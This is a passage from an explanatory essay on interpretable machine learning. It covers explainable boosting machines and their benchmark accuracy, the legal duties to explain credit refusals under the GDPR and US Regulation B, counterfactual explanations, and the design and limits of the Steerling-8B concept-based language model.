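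The Rashomon set also creates a problem for readable models. Two equally accurate models could reject the same applicant for different reasons, or one could reject her and the other accept her. Each explanation would be faithful to its own model, but neither would explain why the lender chose one model over the other. Rudin considers this variety useful because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them.

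Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

### Does the accuracy claim still hold?

The early evidence for EBMs was good. Researchers often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' model scored 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with XGBoost, both at default settings, on five datasets. The EBM was ahead on three, including heart disease (0.916 against 0.870), level on one, and slightly behind on credit card fraud.

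*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 51 datasets selected from 1,053 and a public ranking that others can join. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a gap of 400 points means the stronger method should win about ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ranking of 99 methods as it stood in October 2026.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 with categories to predict | 13 with numbers to predict |
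|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 1,225 | 1,212 |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

With default settings, the EBM is about level with XGBoost overall, and its main weakness is predicting numbers. "Tuned and combined" means the testers tried many settings and blended the best results. XGBoost gains more from this than the EBM does, and should then beat it on about 65% of datasets. Blending also makes the EBM somewhat harder to read, because each prediction then depends on several sets of curves.

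Kumo-Tabular should beat even the tuned EBM on about 98% of datasets. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. The user supplies past cases along with the new one, and the network makes a prediction without further training. These models are improving quickly. In May, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported a rating of 1,638 for its standard version, and by October 11 other entries had overtaken it.

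Elo ratings count wins regardless of their margin. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain of tabular foundation models over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. The advantage seems consistent in lending, where *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

Rudin's claim was therefore reasonable when the rivals were boosted trees, especially for yes-or-no predictions, but it no longer holds against the best models of 2026. Rudin objects, however, to comparisons on fixed datasets. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data brought significant improvements. That is a good reason to train a readable model first, but a lender could then train a foundation model on the corrected data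 and benefit from both the corrections and the stronger model.

Rudin's stricter rule applies only where a readable model does equally well, so it would now let many lenders keep their black boxes. The milder rule looks more useful today because it would let a regulator see how much accuracy a lender gains by giving up readable reasons. A gain of two percentage points may not be worth losing those reasons.

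### Where the curves mislead

An EBM's curves describe the model faithfully, but they are easy to misread as facts about the world. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* also covers a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the four largest contributions came from their total number of hospital stays and the numbers in the past year, six months and three months. Each added between 0.21 and 0.31 to the log-odds, and together they tripled the odds. Someone who looked only at the top entry would badly underestimate how much past stays mattered to the prediction.

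Correlated features can even reverse a curve. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adding a feature closely correlated with asthma to the pneumonia data and retraining would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) reports that the pair terms in EBMs can include false interactions between redundant features, and that a single feature can dominate all the pairs.

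Size is another limit. The 30-day model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read as a whole, and Caruana and colleagues showed only the top six terms for each of three patients. They say fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but that would still make a long explanation. This form of model also leaves out effects that depend on three or more features at once.

Readers can understand a model's curves only if they also understand the features plotted. For example, the German credit data has a category that mixes sex and marital status, and an applicant would learn no more from a clear graph of it than from its Clarify score.

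The approach does not work for images, because a curve for the brightness of one pixel means nothing. Rudin describes a different kind of readable model, a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. The similarity scores determine the answer, and the network is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one, but a reader still cannot see why it finds two throats similar. Raw text poses much the same problem as images, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Some developers have nevertheless tried to build readable language models, such as Steerling-8B.

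### Choosing an EBM on a platform

It is unclear whether any machine learning platform trains an EBM by default. The explanation services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft explain whatever model the customer has built. EBM software is ready for ordinary use, however. InterpretML is free, and Erickson and colleagues ran the EBM through AutoGluon, an established framework for practical work. An EBM takes somewhat longer to train than similar models, but its predictions are among the fastest available because the computer only looks up numbers and adds them.

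An EBM would require much less of a platform than Clarify did. The platform would only need to offer the model as the first choice and display its curves. Nobody would have to configure an explainer or pay for thousands of extra predictions. A lender already using an EBM would not have been affected when Amazon closed Clarify to new customers, because an EBM's reasons come with every prediction.

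## A refused loan and the reasons the law requires

Lenders in the European Union and the United States often have to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether or not their models supply any. The American rule dates from the 1970s. The leading European case began with a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The customer with very good credit

In its judgment in that case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union calls the customer CK. A mobile phone operator turned her down because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This requirement applies when a computer alone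 makes a decision that significantly affects someone.

Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had sent her a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, and CK sued again.

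This time the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information.

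The court had good reason to want a check. CK had been told that her credit was very good, but she was refused on an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The company's explanation was easy to follow but apparently did not describe the decision. The invented letter that blamed card debts for a midnight refusal had the same fault.

### What the Court required

The Vienna court put its questions to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that it does contain one. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

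The explanation must be concise, easy to access and in plain language. The Court ruled that neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A log of every multiplication in a neural network would therefore fail, even though it would be completely accurate. Companies also cannot use the complexity of their calculations as an excuse for not explaining them.

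According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and "how they have been used". The Court suggested that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. If the real assessment differed from the score CK had been told about, the company has to explain the difference. She is also entitled to see the real profile.

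It is less clear how she would find out that an explanation was false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to verify it. The Court of Justice did not give her the formula or the list of other people's scores. She can check that the company has her correct date of birth, but someone has to see the calculation to check that the explanation matches it.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

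Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access that would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Secrecy can still limit what she learns, but the company no longer sets that limit. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company has to explain its algorithm but does not have to disclose it. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, considers it unsettled when and how companies should hand over their secrets. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body within two weeks of the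 ruling to alert it to the new duty.

An official may be the only outsider who can test whether an explanation is true. If the score is a weighted sum, the official could recalculate it from the formula and CK's data. If it comes from a large neural network, the official would need the exact inputs and a working copy of the model from the day of the refusal. A company that retrains its model every month and keeps only the latest version could not supply that copy.

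### The American rule: the principal reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants a statement of specific reasons, or to tell them how to get one. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, applies to every credit decision, whether a computer or a loan officer makes it.

The lender has to state the principal reasons for refusing the loan, without leaving any out. It may not just write that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Under the regulation's official interpretations, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to mention it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

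But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against her. A true list of factors can therefore meet the American rule even if it leaves the applicant baffled, much as MYCIN could truthfully cite its rule about tetracycline though it had no information about what the drug does to children's teeth. Such a list would probably not be enough in Europe.

These quotations all come from *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, wrote it for lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB told them they could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also said that the notices help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and that lenders are less likely to discriminate when they know they will have to explain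 their decisions.

A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of sample reasons in Regulation B. Lenders using AI often could not rely on the checklist, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). For example, according to the trade publication DSNews, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably have to name the specific behaviour, since "purchasing history" is too general.

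The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It gave general reasons, saying that it wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It also called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

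The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. A lender whose model is too opaque to yield accurate reasons still cannot "accurately describe" the factors it scored, so the 2022 circular's main conclusion follows from the regulation itself. The bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B in April 2026, but Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) lists changes in three other areas: unintentional discrimination, the discouraging of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations have challenged those changes in court.

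In practice, lenders probably have less to fear from the bureau than they did in 2023, although other agencies and the states also enforce consumer law. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer lawyers, advises readers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. An unconfirmed report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a May 2026 circular that would restore much of the 2022 text.

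From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions about them, show them all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help an applicant whose file contains someone else's bankruptcy, but an applicant whose data are all correct would still need to know which data affected the decision.

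### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides the duty to explain "high-risk" systems between the companies that build them and the companies that use them. These systems include those that rate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Article 13 requires the builder to design the system so that users, such as lenders, can interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but Article 13 does not oblige anyone to build an explanation tool into the product.

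Under Article 86, someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the lender for an explanation, provided that the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The lender must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 is more useful to an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision after seeing the model's rating, because Article 15 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing".

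Lenders do not yet have to comply with all of this. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 13. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A credit model on the market by the new date will generally be exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

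It is unclear whether applicants already have the right in Article 86. The article appears to apply, because those postponements do not affect its chapter, the ninth, and the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6, which classifies systems, is postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which is in force. The lender's argument seems somewhat stronger, because a use on the list becomes high-risk only through Article 6. Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, an applicant in the EU is safer relying on the GDPR wherever it applies.

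### When a ranked list of scores is enough

Together, the rules require reasons that are specific to the applicant, understandable to her, and true of the lender's actual decision. A list of feature scores, such as the Shapley values that Amazon's Clarify computed, meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the other two depends on the features and on how the lender produced the scores.

The three reasons from Amazon's credit tutorial show how this can go wrong. An American lender could put the first, having no current account, in a notice. The second, a loan purpose of "others", is hardly specific. By giving the third, which combines sex and marital status, the lender would admit to breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination on either basis. Disclosing that reason would serve one of the purposes Congress intended for the list, but it would be better for the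 lender to check the list before using the model.

In the US, the official interpretations of Regulation B accept more than one method of picking the principal reasons for refusing a loan. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. If two comparisons put different reasons first, as happened with the imaginary lender, both lists could be lawful, and the lender need not tell the applicant which comparison it used.

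Amazon suggests a baseline that gives a score of zero to features nobody can act on, which is riskier. If one of those features was a principal reason for the refusal, it drops off the list, and the notice breaks the rule against omitting principal reasons.

In a footnote to the 2022 circular, the bureau warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is no longer in effect, but the problem remains. Suppose a lender's notices give four reasons, based on Clarify's sampled scores. If the fourth and fifth features have nearly equal scores, a second run could swap them, and the applicant would get a different letter about the same decision.

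An explainable boosting machine avoids the approximation, but someone still has to turn "hour of application, +1.9" into a sentence. In Europe the lender would also have to explain how the hour affected the decision, for example "You applied at one in the morning, and our system treats night-time applications as much riskier than daytime ones." Few lenders would want to send that letter, and some would probably fix the model instead.

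Feature scores cannot supply everything Article 86 covers. If a loan officer took part, the explanation must describe the system's role, which depends on whether the officer could overrule the rating and what other information the officer considered. The model has no record of this, so the lender's software would have to keep one.

### "With 3,000 more income you would have been accepted"

The Court's suggestion about changes in the data points to a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can provide them without opening up its model. A program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. If x is her data, f the model's predicted risk and t the highest risk the lender accepts, the program searches for the altered data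 x′ that solve

$$\min_{x'} \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{s_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le t$$

Here s_i is how much feature i typically varies between applicants. Dividing by it makes a change in income comparable with a change in years.

Suppose a lender accepts risks of up to 30%. An applicant earns 31,000 a year, owes 9,000 on her credit cards and has been in her job for four years.

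| Change (invented figures) | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | Refused |
| 3,000 more income | 29% | Accepted |
| 4,000 less card debt | 29% | Accepted |
| 3,000 more income from a new employer | 33% | Refused |

If incomes typically vary by 15,000 and card debts by 5,000, the first change has a size of 0.2 and the second a size of 0.8. The program picks the extra income because it is the smaller change, and this is included in the letter to her. The statement is exactly true of the model. It is also short and easy to understand, which is presumably why this kind of explanation appealed to the Court.

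She might find it much easier to pay off 4,000 of debt than to get a rise, but the formula doesn't account for that. The letter could list both routes, and perhaps a third, although with 20 features there may be hundreds. In the last row of the table, she takes the advice, finds a better-paid job and applies again, but the lender refuses her because her time in the job has gone back to zero. The search missed this because it changed her income and held everything else fixed.

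The advice can also go out of date. The counterfactual describes the model that refused her, and by the time she has the extra income, the lender may have trained a new one with stricter requirements for people like her. A lender could promise to honour the old terms for a year, but the Court did not require this.

Precise counterfactuals can also compromise the model's secrecy, because each one reveals a point on the border between refusal and acceptance. If the model is a weighted sum of 20 facts, 20 suitable points are enough to work out the relative weights. A lender can make this harder by rounding its figures, but then applicants get slightly less exact information.

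A true counterfactual can hide the main reason. In the readable model from the midnight example, the woman with heavy card debts had a total of +0.5, including +1.9 for the hour of her application. If she had paid off her cards and earned enough to move her income term from +0.3 to −0.5, her total would have been −1.3 and her risk 21%, under the limit of 30%. The lender could therefore truthfully write that she would have got the loan with no card debt and a higher income, without telling her that applying at noon would have been enough.

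That letter alone would not satisfy Regulation B, because the hour was a principal reason for the refusal. It might not satisfy the Court's wording either, since the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. To satisfy both, the lender would have to send the principal reasons with a counterfactual, and generate them from the version of the model used to refuse her.

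## Steerling-8B and Clarity: a language model and platform built to be explained

Explainable boosting machines do not work for raw text. Guide Labs, a start-up, has instead built Steerling-8B, a language model in which only the last step of the calculation is readable. The company introduced the model in February (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). It has about 8 billion adjustable numbers, and anyone can download it. In June the company opened Clarity, a chat service that runs on the model, to invited users. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), published in August, describes the design and its drawbacks.

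Julius Adebayo, who heads the company, worked with colleagues in 2018 to test pixel-highlighting methods on scrambled networks. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) calls explaining a finished model "reading tea leaves". Ordinary training rewards a network only for its predictions, so its internal numbers need not correspond to ideas a person would recognise. Adebayo proposes supplying those ideas during training.

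Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire dispute the premise. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in ordinary networks are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. If that holds widely, there is less need to rebuild the models. Someone would still have to combine the descriptions of many neurons to explain a single answer, which Guide Labs wants the model to do by default.

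### What a user sees after clicking on a passage

In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) ask the service about the fauna of Africa. A panel next to the answer, headed "Explanations", at first lists the most common concepts in the whole chat, such as wildlife. The answer is divided into short stretches of text called chunks, and when the user clicks on one, the panel shows the concepts behind it. A second view shows the passages in the training data that most resemble the chunk.

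Clarity's users don't have to configure an explainer or choose a baseline, so explainability is more fully integrated than it ever was on the big cloud platforms. Clarity is also much narrower, because it explains only its maker's own model, unlike Amazon's similarly named Clarify.

The February demonstration of Steerling also had a third view, which marked the words in the prompt that most influenced a chunk. Clarity opened without this view, which Plant and Guo promised to add in the following months. Guide Labs' home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, already advertises Clarity with the line "Understand which part of the prompt is responsible for the output." No post title on the company's blog between June and late October announces the feature, so it is unclear whether invited users have it yet. Developers can compute these influence scores from the downloadable model.

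Those scores come from integrated gradients, the stepwise method that Google also offers. Steerling has an unusually good baseline for it. It is a diffusion language model, so it fills in hidden words in blocks instead of always writing the next one. During training, a program replaces random words with a mask marker and the model learns to restore them. The model has therefore seen the mask used to mean "no word here", whereas Clarify had to test made-up applicants unlike anyone in the training data. Strictly, only the two ends of the path from mask to word are familiar to the model, because training never includes a blend of the two, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as familiar.

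### How the score for a word becomes a sum

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the basic idea, the concept bottleneck, in 2020 for programs that classify things. The program first estimates a set of human-defined concepts, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. For example, a program that grades arthritis from X-rays might estimate bone spurs and the width of the joint. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, one of Steerling's designers, and colleagues later adapted this to programs that generate things. No list of concepts covers everything in a text or picture, so they added a second channel for whatever the list leaves out.

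In Steerling, an ordinary neural network of 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. Most language models turn this list directly into a score for each of the roughly 100,000 words and word pieces they can write. Steerling first breaks the list down into concepts. One small network estimates how strongly each of 33,732 labelled concepts is present, from 0 to 1. Another does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which are unlabelled and formed by the model itself during training. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

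Each concept also has its own fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The program multiplies that list by the concept's strength, adds up the results, and subtracts the total from the original list. What is left is the remainder. The score of word y is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where k and u are the strengths of the labelled and unknown concepts, K and U are their lists, ε is the remainder, and W_y is a list belonging to the word. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products.

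Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the model has to complete "The elephants crossed the". The list for "river" is (2, 1) and the list for "road" is (1, 2).

| Part (invented figures) | Strength × list | Adds to "river" | Adds to "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0.8 × (1, 1) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Rivers and lakes | 0.6 × (1, −1) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| An unknown concept | 0.4 × (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
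| Remainder | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | (2.1, 0.1) | 4.3 | 2.3 |

A lead of 2.0 makes "river" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "road". Setting "rivers and lakes" to zero cuts the lead to 0.8, which makes "river" 2.2 times as likely. Anyone can predict this change exactly from the table before running the model. At this step, Steerling passes a counterfactual test as well as an explainable boosting machine does.

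The example also shows how a correct list of concepts can mislead. Wildlife contributes most to "river", but it contributes just as much to "road", so removing it would leave the odds between the two words unchanged. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by how much they add to the words the model wrote, so a concept that raised all the alternatives equally can rank first. Because of this baseline problem, a user would need the difference between the two columns to learn why the model wrote one word instead of the other.

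### Who wrote the 33,732 labels

Nobody could label a trillion words by hand, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to do it. A language model from another company tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Atlas grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. It then trained a smaller program to apply the resulting concepts to all of Steerling's training text. Most of the concepts are subjects, such as law or gradient clipping, but about 80 describe tone.

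The labels are noisy. Madsen and colleagues had an AI judge rate how well the smaller program's concepts fitted unseen passages, and the average rating was 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means "moderately present". Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects labelled concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, but it can reproduce labels like these accurately and still repeat their mistakes.

An AI-written name can sound sensible even when the passages behind it have little in common, so the team also ran two tests with people. For each of 100 concepts, they showed annotators the words that turn up unusually often in its passages, but not its name. In 55% of responses, the annotators saw a recognisable idea, and in 17% they saw mostly noise. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the Atlas names averaged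 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names taken from neighbouring concepts scored 2.72 or less.

That is good evidence that the naming method works, although 34 concepts are a thousandth of the list. But the study compared names with training text, so its result did not depend on what Steerling had learned. To test the model itself, the team identified the words each concept promotes most strongly and asked an AI judge whether they matched the label. The version tuned to follow instructions, which Clarity uses, averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the words fit and 3 means that many do not.

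The unknown concepts get their names afterwards, so the names are post hoc explanations, the kind Steerling was supposed to make unnecessary. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes the same procedure of looking at the words a concept makes more likely. Adebayo's examples include a concept for British spelling and one for the word "you" in six languages.

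### What exactness does not guarantee

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that the concept step removes the direct path from the network to the output layer. With the remainder included, however, the parts always add up to the original list, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without the split. Exactness by itself is easy to achieve, because the remainder would make the sum come out right even if someone replaced all the concepts with random lists.

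The sum is informative only if the remainder is small and the concepts match their labels. Training encourages both by penalising the model when the concepts fail to account for the network's list, and by randomly dropping some of the remainder so that the model cannot depend on it. In the instruction-tuned model, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions, and the remainder for 11%. The 89% includes the unknown concepts, so the share with a readable label is smaller.

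Guide Labs found that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without it from the start hurt performance more. Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with no remainder, and it chose the sensible ending to an everyday story 31% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary version, so they kept the remainder.

Labelled and unknown concepts can also carry the same information. The team's measure of this overlap nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86. If half of an idea's influence comes through an unknown concept, the labelled concept's entry understates that influence, much as one count of hospital stays understated the effect of all four counts in the readmission model.

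A concept can also contain more than its label suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be exactly correct, but the reader would still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Something similar may be happening in one of Clarity's demonstrations. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the model described a man. Plant and Guo suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender-neutral. They conclude that users can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But someone looking for gender bias would have been unlikely to start with that label, and a neutral description does not show that the model would rate a man and a woman equally.

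A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the last step, where changing a concept's strength changes the score by a known amount. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also describes an experiment in which suppressing harmful concepts, or replacing the model's concept strengths with those of a refusal, reduced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. This is evidence that the concepts together control a good deal. The objection has more force against the labels, because replacing a whole pattern shows only that the pattern matters, and every label in it could be wrong. It also has more force against everything that happens before the concepts.

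### Asking WHY a second time

MYCIN could answer a second WHY, but Steerling can answer only the first. It can show that "wildlife" had a strength of 0.8, but 32 layers of ordinary neural network compute that number, and those layers are no more readable than those in other language models.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this. They define inherent interpretability as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand the entire model. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a glass-box model, but the guarantee leaves out a lot of what people want from an explanation. Suppose a lender asks Steerling about the woman who applied at one in the morning, and the model recommends refusal. "Consumer debt" could top the list of concepts because the recommendation is about debt, even if the hour was the main influence on the earlier layers.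 The list would describe the last step exactly but repeat the mistake of the letter that gave her cards as the reason. Scores for the words in the prompt might reveal the influence of the hour, but Clarity lacked those scores when it opened.

The team's experiments suggest that the earlier layers do not automatically use a concept's list of numbers the way the last step does. To steer the model towards a concept, the team adds the concept's list to the network's activations some layers before the end. When they tried this after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained with such additions, so they added a phase that trained it to respond to them.

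The extra training raised steering's score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of how clearly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering was still no better at bringing up a subject than putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, which had scored 1.16 before the extra training.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a related problem in ordinary language models. A direction in a network's activations, meaning a pattern of numbers that can be added in larger or smaller amounts, may not stand for one concept, though researchers often assume it does. Hewitt trained one direction that steered a model to four different tasks depending on how much of it was added. Two other directions each produced their own task when added separately, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt did not test Steerling, whose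 last step is additive by design, but the result is a reason not to assume that its earlier layers are also additive.

Madsen and colleagues claim another advantage over post hoc methods. Because Guide Labs fixed the list of concepts before training, explanations from two equally accurate versions of Steerling would at least use the same vocabulary. That would make the explanations easier to compare, but they could still disagree, as with any Rashomon set.

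### Similar passages are not sources

Training data attribution means tracing an output to the examples a model learned from. The most direct test would be to remove a passage, train the model again and see whether the output changes, but doing this for each answer is impractical. Influence functions, the usual mathematical shortcut, also require too much computation at this scale, according to Madsen and colleagues.

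Clarity therefore searches for training text that resembles the answer. Guide Labs has stored a list of 1,024 numbers for each of about 11 billion chunks of training text. When a user clicks on part of an answer, the program averages Steerling's activations over that part, converts the average into the same format, and looks for the closest matches. In a test with 1,000 chunks from the collection, the search returned the chunk itself among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not which passages influenced the model.

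The stored lists also come from a different neural network. Madsen and colleagues argue that similarity is meaningful when it reflects how the model itself represents text. Their system meets that condition only indirectly, through a small network trained to translate between the two networks' formats.

They explicitly claim similarity, not causation. The company was less careful in March, when it wrote of "the specific training documents that shaped" an output. One of its examples shows the difference between similarity and causation. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the search found a passage about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president. The two have the same form, but nobody could learn from the Lincoln passage that Obama was the 44th president.

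The search is still useful for showing what kind of material the training data contains. If an answer about explosives closely matches several forum posts, a developer knows to look at those posts before training the next model. The developer won't know whether deleting them would change the answer until someone tries it.

### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept step weakens a language model by training models of many sizes with and without it, using both the diffusion method and the usual next-word method. The models with concepts were slightly weaker, although many researchers had expected a much larger loss from making a model's parts readable. The gap did not grow with scale. If anything, the models with concepts improved slightly faster as computing power increased, probably because the smallest ones started at a disadvantage. The concept step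 makes up 89% of the parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network of 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling, and with the same list of concepts it would make up under 1% in the largest models.

Larger training runs also made the models more interpretable by the team's own measures. Bigger models kept labelled and unknown concepts further apart, and models trained on more text had concepts that matched their labels better.

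The team describes the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list for the matched runs range only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times as many calculations as the largest of these runs. Its error was 2.72, a little higher than the 2.61 predicted from the smaller models, which is close for such a long extrapolation. The team did not compare Steerling with an otherwise identical model without concepts, so the penalty for using concepts at 8 billion parameters is an estimate.

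Steerling-8B's developers compared it with other developers' models of similar size, most of which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

| Model | Average before instruction tuning (7 tests) | Average after (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
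| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about six points below the average of the other models, which is the basis for the claim that it comes within roughly 10% of them. In the tuned version, which Clarity's users get, the gap is about 12 points, or a quarter of the other models' average. Some of the gap surely comes from the smaller training budget, and Madsen and colleagues also blame a shortage of mathematics and code in the training text. Nobody can say how much comes from the concepts without a matching model that lacks them.

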